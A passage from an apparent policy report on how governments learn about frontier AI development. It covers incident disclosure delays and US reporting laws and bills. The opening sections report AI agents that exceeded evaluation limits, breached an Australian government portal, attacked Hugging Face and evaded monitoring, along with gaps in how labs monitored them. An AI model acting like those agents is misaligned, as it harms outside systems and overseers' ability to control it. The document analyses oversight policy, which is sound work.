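- 19 September: the offices of the prime minister and several other ministers heard of the breach, as did the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute.
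- 22 September: officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI. Until then, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).
- 24 September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public.

KBIA also quotes a breach date of 18 July, which conflicts with the June date in the tabled documents. OpenAI's delay is usually given as 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That count runs from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. Using Australian dates for both gives 83 days, and the agency read the email on day 84.

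OpenAI was responsible for most, but not all, of the delay. Services Australia initially rated the incident "low" in impact, and a written briefing for ministers said it had no regulatory implications. Officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to promise not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Secrecy protected the portal while it was online with a known flaw, but this reason for secrecy became much weaker once the agency took the portal down, nine days before the announcement.

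### The delays compared

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had been involved in incidents during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. In September, after a press report, Google confirmed an incident during a Gemini test in May. Where there is no public evidence that a government was told earlier, the table lists the date of public disclosure as the latest date on which a government could have learned of the incident.

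| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI and Medicare (Australian dates) | Anthropic's evaluations | Google's Gemini test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident began | 11 July | 19 June | April | May |
| Company knew | 20 July, after earlier warnings | By 12 August | No date found | No date found |
| Affected party knew | Attack: by 16 July; OpenAI's role: 20 July | Email sent 10 September, read 11 September | No date found | No date found |
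| A government knew | Attack: by 16 July; OpenAI's role: by 21 July | Email sent 10 September, read 11 September | By 30 July | By September |
| Public knew | Attack: 16 July; OpenAI's role: 21 July | 24 September | 30 July | September |
| **Delay from start to government** | Attack: up to 5 days; OpenAI's role: up to 10 days | 83 days to the email, 84 to its reading | Up to about 4 months | Up to about 5 months |
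| **Delay from company's knowledge to government** | Up to 1 day | At least 29 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Delay from start to public** | Attack: 5 days; OpenAI's role: 10 days | 97 days | 3 to 4 months | 3 to 5 months |

The first two columns differ because Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and told both law enforcement and the public before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own tests. Services Australia did not notice the breach of its systems. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

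An incident that stays inside a company has no outside victim to report it. The administrator-level compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July was one such incident. OpenAI published its technical report on the compromise 52 days later, and might never have done so if other agents had not later attacked Hugging Face. A government would find it just as hard to detect an agent that sabotaged a company's own research.

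The four columns also cover only a small and unrepresentative sample of cases. By the October hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. Most of these cases have no public timeline.

Sometimes a government runs the test itself and has direct access to the evidence. OpenAI separately disclosed that its models had exceeded the intended limits of outside evaluations, including one run by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

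### Testing, training or everyday use

None of the four incidents is known to have involved agents that staff had assigned to AI research. The attack on Hugging Face came from an evaluation of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. Anthropic's and Google's incidents also happened during tests. These incidents are evidence about how well companies contain capable models, but they do not show that a coding agent helping a researcher would behave the same way.

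The Medicare case is harder to classify. OpenAI called the work an "internal evaluation", while Albanese said OpenAI's research team had used an internal model to study public spending on medicines. He assumed the purpose was commercial. The work was everyday internal use if staff wanted the findings themselves, but testing if they wanted to see how well the agent could produce them. If a law covered only one of the two, whether a company had to report could depend on how it labelled the work.

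The July incident is still relevant to research automation for two reasons. First, the model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no outsider could have examined it as a product. Second, some of the early warnings in May came from training runs, which are part of building the next model.

OpenAI had long used automated systems to read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had concentrated on staff use of coding agents and paid less attention to training and evaluation. A government would not have learned of this gap from a statement that the company "monitors its internal models."

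### What OpenAI said and changed

OpenAI attributes the July incident to a rare combination of circumstances: some test tasks were impossible to complete as intended, the models kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents led them further off course. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test. According to the technical report, the monitoring OpenAI has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, and the team would still have had to act on the alert, whereas in June staff received an alert and let the test continue.

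By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the prototype's model family, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the prototype itself. It then found another version from the same family still in light use and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI is extending its monitoring to every task in which a model can use tools, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Staff who respond to a serious alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A new protocol will define which behaviour staff must escalate and who decides on pauses. The protocol's published outline covers notifying affected parties "where appropriate" but does not mention governments.

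Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI delayed giving notice in the Medicare case because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He said the company had learned that it is better to give notice with partial information and to make sure the notice reaches the right parts of a government. A company needs time to avoid false alarms, but that does little to justify waiting 29 days to send even a short warning, or sending it to a public tip-off address. OpenAI had an Australian team, which the Signals Directorate contacted on 16 September.

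OpenAI is also reviewing its past agent runs for other incidents. It said the review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 graphics processing units and cost more than $500,000 a day. A retrospective review also uncovered the Medicare case, so when a government first learns of an incident can depend on how much the company spends on reviewing past runs.

On 16 September OpenAI introduced a framework for publicly reporting "misalignment", its term for model behaviour that nobody intended. According to an Australian official's email, OpenAI would publish incidents ready for disclosure within six business days, and those needing minor investigation within 12. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible" but no fixed deadline. Early publication could expose a flaw that the victim has not yet fixed, but these are also the cases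 that matter most to outsiders. The first six reports did not include the Medicare breach.

### Would state law have required a report?

The Institute for Progress claimed in August that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident. The claim is correct for New York, because the act does not take effect until January 2027. California's law was in force, so whether it required disclosure depends on its definition of a "critical safety incident".

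Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists three kinds of reportable incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but nobody was hurt. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. An unsupervised cyberattack can qualify, but none of the published accounts suggests harm near the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

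The law's fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, but it need not cause injury or damage.

OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking of assigned targets, not escape from the test, so the exception for evaluations may not apply. The company called the incident "unprecedented" and described the agents' abilities as a critical shift in the security landscape, which supports a finding of increased risk. The weakest point is deception, because it is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI by circumventing its technical controls. IFP is therefore probably right about California, though the text can also support the opposite view.

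A duty to report might have made little difference in late July. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, so if that period had started on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's public statement. Counting from 5 July, when responders discovered the internal compromise, would have been more useful. Under a 72-hour deadline, which New York has adopted and a bill in Congress proposes, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face. Under California's deadline, it would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Either deadline would have helped only if the law covered a serious loss of control that had not yet harmed anyone.

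California's legislators had moved away from such a rule in 2025, when they amended SB 53 before passing it to narrow some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, now calls its failure to cover the OpenAI hack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

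The Medicare breach fits the definition even less well, because it hurt nobody and the barriers that the agent evaded belonged mainly to the Australian portal. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 27 August, two weeks before it sent its email. But the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (Goodwin, 2025) lists no foreign governments among the bodies with which the state may share incident reports. Australia is now considering its own mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this.

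## The compulsory US survey of 2023 to 2025 and the voluntary agreements since

The US federal government has only once tried to make AI developers report regularly on models still in development. President Biden introduced this requirement in Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Since then, federal officials have relied mainly on agreements that companies appear free to leave.

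### What the survey asked

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Biden used only Title VII of the act, which lets the government gather information. Section 705, which is part of Title VII, lets the president require reports, inspect a company's records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Title I is far more coercive, because it lets the government put its own orders ahead of those from a company's other customers and perhaps force the company to accept new work.

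On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning the most powerful models. In September, BIS proposed replacing the single survey with quarterly reporting (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal covered anyone in the United States who trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold California later adopted. It also covered owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about eleven and a half days.

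Each quarter, a company would email BIS about any such training run or cluster, including those it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days for any follow-up. BIS thought that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and estimated that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that comes to about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time.

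The questions had to cover four topics:

- current and planned work on training and developing models, including how the company protected training from interference;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them from theft;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done about them;
- anything else about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities and risks that raised national security concerns.

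The four topics did not include the use of AI in research, but BIS could still have asked about it, because the topics were a minimum and two of them were broad. For example, it could have asked under the first topic which parts of a training run AI agents had designed.

The trigger for reporting was less suitable, because a company had to notify BIS when it trained a large model or acquired a large cluster, not when it changed how it did research. If it finished a large model in January and gave most of its research to agents running on that model in the spring, it might have had no new activity to report in July.

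The six-month look-ahead was the proposal's best feature for a government worried about surprise, because BIS would often have heard of a model before training began. The state laws described earlier require no notice of planned training. A sudden change could still have gone unreported for months. If a company had decided on 16 April to start a large training run in May, its next notification would have been due on 15 July, and it could have answered BIS's questions as late as mid-August. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* warned that quarterly reports might miss rapid breakthroughs. The institute asked BIS to request extra reports between the regular dates and to let individual employees and third parties submit information voluntarily.

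Nobody outside the government can judge how useful the 2024 survey was, because Section 705 forbids officials to publish the answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defence. The rule protected the companies' secrets but left little evidence for designing a better survey.

### Objections to the survey

Some critics objected to how BIS chose which companies had to report. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticised the use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. A threshold based on a single training run could miss research automation, because a company could run thousands of copies of a model that fell just below it.

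The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) has since suggested a threshold that would cover developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Because either condition is enough, the threshold would include a laboratory that met the spending condition but sold nothing, which California's revenue test leaves out.

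Other critics questioned the legal basis. A Mercatus Center paper highlighted the order's reliance on a "Cold War–era law", and Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans called the reporting requirements "overreach". The act does allow studies of whether US industry can support national defence. BIS argued that makers of military aircraft and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know whether the underlying models were reliable and secure.

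This argument is strong for questions about stolen weights or dangerous capabilities. A question about how much research a company gives to agents has a less direct link to defence. BIS could reply that the act treats the international competitiveness of US industry as part of that industry's ability to support defence, and that the speed of research affects competitiveness. It could also argue that agents with little supervision might introduce flaws into models that the military later uses. No court has ruled on either argument.

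BIS had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order, so quarterly reporting never began. The January 2024 survey is the only known time the federal government has compelled frontier developers as a group to answer questions about their models.

### The power that remains

Trump's revocation cancelled the instruction to survey AI companies but did not change the Defense Production Act. BIS received its survey powers through Executive Order 13603 of 2012, which it cited in the 2024 proposal. Therefore, the administration could probably send frontier developers a new compulsory survey without waiting for Congress.

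BIS still surveys other industries. Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement in November 2026 that BIS would survey about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. The announcement does not make clear whether they must answer. A survey of frontier developers would go to far fewer companies, and some of its questions would be similar to ones BIS already asks. Most BIS surveys cover employment, research and investment, which are close to headcount and capital share, two of the metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed.

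The act would be an unreliable basis for a permanent scheme, however, because most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Congress has renewed parts of the act at least 53 times since 1950, but it let them lapse from October to November 2025. A stopgap funding law has since moved the next expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, under the bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Section 705 appears to expire then too, so an unrelated budget dispute could end a company's duty to report from one month to the next.

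The maximum fine for refusing to provide information is $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. A pending House bill would raise it to $100,000. The threat of criminal prosecution probably matters more to executives than the fine.

Companies may also be more wary of the act because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use it against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably meant Title I. Biden's survey makes it harder for a company to argue that the act does not apply to AI. But a company that fears Title I has a reason to answer a Title VII survey as narrowly as it can, since the same government would read its answers.

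In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Trump to revive compulsory reporting under Title VII for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. It gave automated AI research and high-impact internal deployment lower priority, listing them only as further areas to consider.

### Testing before release

CAISI's main source of information is its testing agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI on 5 May 2026. The agreements let government specialists evaluate models before the public can use them, so officials do not have to rely on a company's own account of what a model can do.

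Such testing could tell CAISI whether a model can do AI research, but not how much of the company's research it does.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release. PPC Land called this a full circle, because Trump had revoked Biden's order 17 months earlier. The comparison is fair in subject matter, but Biden's survey was compulsory, while Trump's review imposed no duty on companies. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the order aimed to protect information systems from attack, protect American intellectual property and develop AI capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called it an important step.

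Little is publicly known about what the review has produced. Goryachev reports on a personal website that the government finalised a framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by early August, and that it provides for testing up to 30 days before public release. A single blog is weak support for these details. If they are correct, the review would begin too late to show how a company first uses a model. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview at least six weeks before the announcement, so a 30-day review would have started at least 12 days after they gained access.

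Reviewers may never see a model that a company doesn't plan to release, such as the research prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

### The accord and the task force

In late September 2026, Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord. They agreed to internal controls, external audits and regular discussions about safety standards, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) describes the accord as a commitment to self-police and quotes Trump calling it "morally binding".

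External audits could produce better information than a company's own statements, but their value to the government depends on what the auditors examine and who receives their findings. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own safety rules has the same limits as the Illinois auditor described earlier. Press accounts of the accord don't mention any duty to report research automation or to send audit results to officials.

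On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, named after his preferred term for the technology. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Other members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the role of the federal government, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. No report had appeared by December, but if the period began with the announcement, it is not due until around 1 February 2027.

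Clayton's early comments suggest that he may not recommend new duties. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes an interview in which he argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harms from AI. Those laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt, and they give a government little information about how a company does its research.

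He also compared AI with aviation and with the financial markets he once regulated as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, where he said the government had promoted both growth and safety. US law requires airlines to notify investigators of accidents, and listed companies to file quarterly accounts and announce certain major events within days. The comparison therefore supports compulsory reporting at least as well as it supports voluntary safeguards.

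The choice of an intelligence chief could still change what the government knows. Outlook India cites a Washington Post report that US intelligence agencies want a larger role in evaluating advanced models. The agencies' experience of handling secrets would help with sensitive figures such as computing budgets, but they may be less willing than CAISI to share what they learn with other agencies or Congress.

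### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. Evaluators working inside a company can see things that model tests cannot reveal, such as whether researchers read the code they approve.

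METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic shows how such an arrangement could work, but it was temporary. It is unclear whether either company had given outside evaluators a lasting role by December 2026.

Embedded evaluators would not automatically inform a government, since officials who relied on METR's published report saw only the redacted version. Officials would learn more if the evaluators could also brief them in confidence, and if the company could not end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

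### If a company stops cooperating

Some participants in the CSET workshop feared that compulsory disclosure would make companies less open in private. But a company can also choose to share less through the voluntary channels at any time. The table compares these channels with the expired survey and with investigations.

| Channel | What the government learns | Can the government check it? | If a company refuses | Known results by December 2026 |
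|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory survey | Training plans, security of weights, red-team results | Yes, through inspections and sworn testimony | A fine of up to $10,000 and possible prosecution | One survey, with secret answers |
| CAISI agreements | Abilities of the models that companies submit | Yes, with its own tests | No known penalty | Agreements with at least five developers |
| Review under the June order | Abilities of models due for release | Yes, for models that companies submit | No known penalty | A framework with four companies, according to Goryachev |
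| White House accord | Whatever companies or auditors share | Only through the auditors | No legal penalty | No published audits known |
| Clayton task force | What companies and others tell it | No known power of its own | No known penalty | None; report due around February 2027 |
| Embedded evaluators | What the company lets them disclose | Not directly | The company can end their access | METR's study gives a partial example |
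| Investigations | Answers about a particular matter | Yes, through documents and testimony | Enforcement through the courts | Inquiries under way |

The voluntary channels that best allow claims to be checked give access to models, but research automation concerns how a company works. CAISI can repeat a test on a model and see whether it gets the same score. To check a claim that people review half of all agent-written code, it would need the company's internal records, which a testing agreement that provides only a model would not include.

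CAISI would notice some refusals to submit models. If a company that had submitted its last three models withheld the fourth, for example, CAISI could ask why. But officials might not notice if a company stopped sharing information about research automation, because they receive no regular reports on it.

### What investigators can compel

Investigators have legal power to demand internal records. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the FTC was investigating AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. Such an investigation can obtain documents that a company would not volunteer, such as messages in which staff discuss an agent's attempts to avoid monitoring.

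But investigators choose their questions to suit a particular suspicion. The FTC's main concerns are unfair competition and the treatment of consumers. It could ask for records of how people supervise AI agents if it suspected a company of making misleading safety claims, but it would have little reason to do so if it were examining subscription prices.

Congress can investigate more broadly and will probably do so in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 and plan to examine, among other subjects, AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Some incoming leaders oppose a single select panel on AI, so several committees may compete to investigate. Companies could then receive overlapping requests that define "AI-led research" differently.

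The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new group of more than two dozen House members, plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Lau and colleagues report that it will draw on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services. Those contacts might help Congress understand an incident within hours, but a caucus cannot issue subpoenas.

Suppose a committee subpoenaed OpenAI's records of how often researchers intervened in agents' work during August 2026. It might learn more about human oversight at the company than any government is known to have learned. But it would learn nothing about Anthropic in the same month, and it would need another subpoena to find out whether OpenAI's researchers were intervening less by December.

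## Bills before the US Congress

Unlike a subpoena, a statute could require every large developer to report the same facts at regular intervals, but Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. Three House bills and a draft by Anthropic would give the federal government more information about what happens inside frontier developers. The AI Incident Reporting Act expressly covers models that can automate AI research, while the better-known FRONTIER Act does not mention research automation.

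### The FRONTIER Act and internal use

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It uses the same computing threshold as the state laws, 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most of its regular duties fall on "large" developers, which have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the previous three years. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and receive the reports.

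A developer counts as large only if it meets both financial conditions, so a laboratory that spent billions on research but sold nothing would have no regular duties, as in California. It would still have to report serious incidents, because that duty applies to every frontier developer. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

Each large developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally and whether to release it. Unlike California's law, the bill would direct an official to set minimum requirements for these frameworks. A company could redact trade secrets from the public version but would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

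The company would also send a confidential summary of an assessment of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, at least every three months or on another schedule that the Under Secretary accepts. The wording resembles California's, but the summaries would go to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, rather than to an emergency agency. The Under Secretary could also prescribe the format of the summaries and might use a template to ask how much research AI agents do, although a company could object that the power to set a format doesn't include the power to require specific content. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) calls the rulemaking authority "narrow".

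The bill bans misleading statements only in the reports that companies publish with new models, not in the confidential summaries. Existing law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a federal agency, but it does not prohibit vague summaries.

The third provision on internal use would require a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred, and to say whether the incident was associated with internal use. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that an earlier draft allowed 15 days, and that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. One of these three is "loss of control" of a model, which California's law counts only if it causes death or injury.

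This rule might have covered the internal compromise that OpenAI found shortly before its agents attacked Hugging Face. But the FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued that it still had control because its staff were able to take the affected service offline.

The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier could examine unredacted records, interview staff and inspect systems, and its work would cover internal use. It would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If a verifier thought that poor human review of AI-written code contributed to catastrophic risk, it could measure that review and report the results to the government.

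The hypothetical developer described earlier, whose agents do 90% of its research, could publish its framework, file its summaries and report its incidents without disclosing that figure. The verifier is the most likely source of the figure, but the bill does not require the verifier to ask for it.

### When a model can automate research

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, on 25 June. He says in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) that the government needs information to act quickly when something goes wrong with a highly capable AI system. The bill would require material-change reports, which are due after a significant change instead of on a regular schedule. A developer would have seven days to notify the Commerce Department after learning, or reasonably believing,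 that a reportable event had occurred.

Anyone who develops or trains a model that Commerce has designated as covered must report certain events. One is evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can "materially accelerate or automate" the research, development, evaluation, engineering or improvement of advanced AI, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. The duty applies whether or not the company has released the model or intends to.

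The bill does not define "unprompted". A literal reading would make the clause useless, because a language model does nothing without input. The word could instead mean that nobody asked the model to do AI research. In that case, a company would have to report an agent that was supposed to tidy a database but began improving the company's training code, but not an agent that improved the code on request. On the broadest reading, "unprompted" means that nobody directed the individual steps, so the clause would also cover an agent that received a general goal and chose its own experiments.

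Only the broadest reading would cover much of today's automation. The work that Claude "led" on Anthropic's index began with requests from people, so it was not unprompted under either of the narrower readings. Under those, the clause might not routinely apply until models find their own research problems, which is level AL5 on the index.

"Materially accelerate" is also undefined, and whether a model meets that test depends on what one measures. In the earlier coding example, AI sped up one task tenfold but the whole project far less, and a company might say that the gain on the whole project was too small to report. The alternative, "automate", may not require a gain in speed, so a model that did all the work at a human pace could qualify.

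Commerce could settle much of this, since it would decide which models and developers to cover and would have to issue guidelines within 180 days of enactment. The company would judge each case first, but Commerce could subpoena its records and fine it up to $2 million for each day of a violation. Anthropic would find it hard to argue that a "dramatic acceleration" of its research had no serious implications, because its own policy treats such an acceleration as a warning threshold. A company without such a policy could argue this more easily.

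The larger limitation is that the clause covers what a model can do but not how much work the company gives it. Suppose a company reports in March that a model can run experiments by itself, then raises the model's share of all experiments from 10% to 90% by December. The model has no new ability, so the company may not owe a new report. But the AI Incident Reporting Act requires supplemental reports when material information emerges, and it lets Commerce add to what reports must include. Commerce could use these provisions to ask for the model's share of the work.

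The bill would also bar governments from using a report to regulate or penalise the company that submitted it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself or to address a risk to national security or public safety. This gives companies a reason to be candid. But if officials learned from a report that nobody reviewed a company's research code, they could act on the report only if they treated the lack of review as a safety risk.

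### An employee's warning about lawful research

An engineer may know things that no official thinks to ask about. She might find, for example, that agents run most of her company's experiments and that managers approve the agents' proposals without reading them. She may consider this dangerous, but no US law limits how much research a company may automate, so a whistleblower law that protects only reports of illegal conduct would not help her. If she reported it, she could lose her job or be sued for breaching a confidentiality agreement.

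Many staff at AI companies are concerned about lawful automation. IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP recommends that Congress legislate on both whistleblower protection and transparency about automated research.

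A law could protect warnings about danger as well as reports of violations, but whom it protected would depend on how it defined danger. If it covered only "catastrophic risk" as SB 53 defines it, the engineer would have to connect the unread proposals to a possible incident with mass casualties or enormous damage. She may not know what harm might follow, even if she knows that nobody reads the proposals.

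A duty to report on research automation would strengthen a whistleblower's position. If a company told the government that people reviewed half of its agents' proposals when in fact they reviewed almost none, it would be breaking the law, and the whistleblower could report the violation.

California's SB 53 already includes whistleblower provisions. In Congress, Obernolte sponsors the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, H.R. 3460. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), H.R. 3460 went to the House Education and Workforce Committee in May 2025. By late November 2026, the committee had not held a markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it.

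The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary confidentially, so an employee could use that channel. But the bill contains no protection against retaliation. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review reports from the public.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic's representatives had been showing members of Congress the company's own draft AI safety bill. Politico cited three people with knowledge of the effort, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft reflected proposals the company had published earlier in the year.

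Developers would have to test their frontier models, be open about the findings and undergo periodic evaluation by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. A developer could pay its evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment if they found an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

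Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The reported terms support his comparison. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary order a company to suspend its internal use of a model without prior court review, whereas Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to persuade a federal judge. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

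An official could misuse a power to stop a company's work, which is an argument for requiring a judge. According to CNA, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026.

The two proposals also differ in what outside reviewers must tell the government, which matters more for tracking research automation. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to send Commerce a full report at least twice a year, whatever they found. Press accounts of Anthropic's draft mention only one duty to inform Commerce, which arises when evaluators find an imminent risk. An evaluator that learned agents did most of a company's research might therefore have no duty to tell the government unless it also found such a risk.

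### Degree of automation or only its risks

| Proposal | What the government would receive | Would it reveal how much research AI does? | Would it reveal risks? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Quarterly summaries, incident reports and verifiers' reports | Only if officials or verifiers ask | Yes, catastrophic risks | Before two House committees; Trahan is revising it |
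| AI Incident Reporting Act | A report within seven days of a reportable event | Partly: it would reveal that a model can automate research | Yes, including attempts to evade oversight | In the House; no known committee vote |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Whatever an employee decides to report | Possibly, at that employee's company | Possibly | Before a House committee; no markup |
| Anthropic's draft | Test findings and warnings of imminent risk | No known requirement | Yes, from the three listed dangers | No known sponsor |

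Suppose people at a company review half of the code its agents write in January and a tenth of it in June, while the model stays the same and nothing goes wrong. The company would have no incident to report under the FRONTIER Act, though a verifier might notice the change. The AI Incident Reporting Act would probably not require a report, because the model had gained no new ability. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator would have to warn the Commerce Department only if the lack of review created an imminent risk. The government might have to rely on an employee to report the change.

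### Federal override of state law

The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government information that now goes to the states, but would stop the states from collecting much of it. States could not enforce "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws this clause is aimed at, so the word "new" may not protect existing laws.

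Supporters want a single set of rules. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and co-sponsor, contrasts the bill's uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office. Companies would no longer have to send similar summaries to several state agencies, and officials close to CAISI would read them. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the summaries and incident reports.

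Opponents fear that Congress would freeze the rules while the technology keeps changing. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called overriding state laws a "generational mistake", according to ArcaMax. He said the draft would turn the minimum requirements set by states into a federal maximum.

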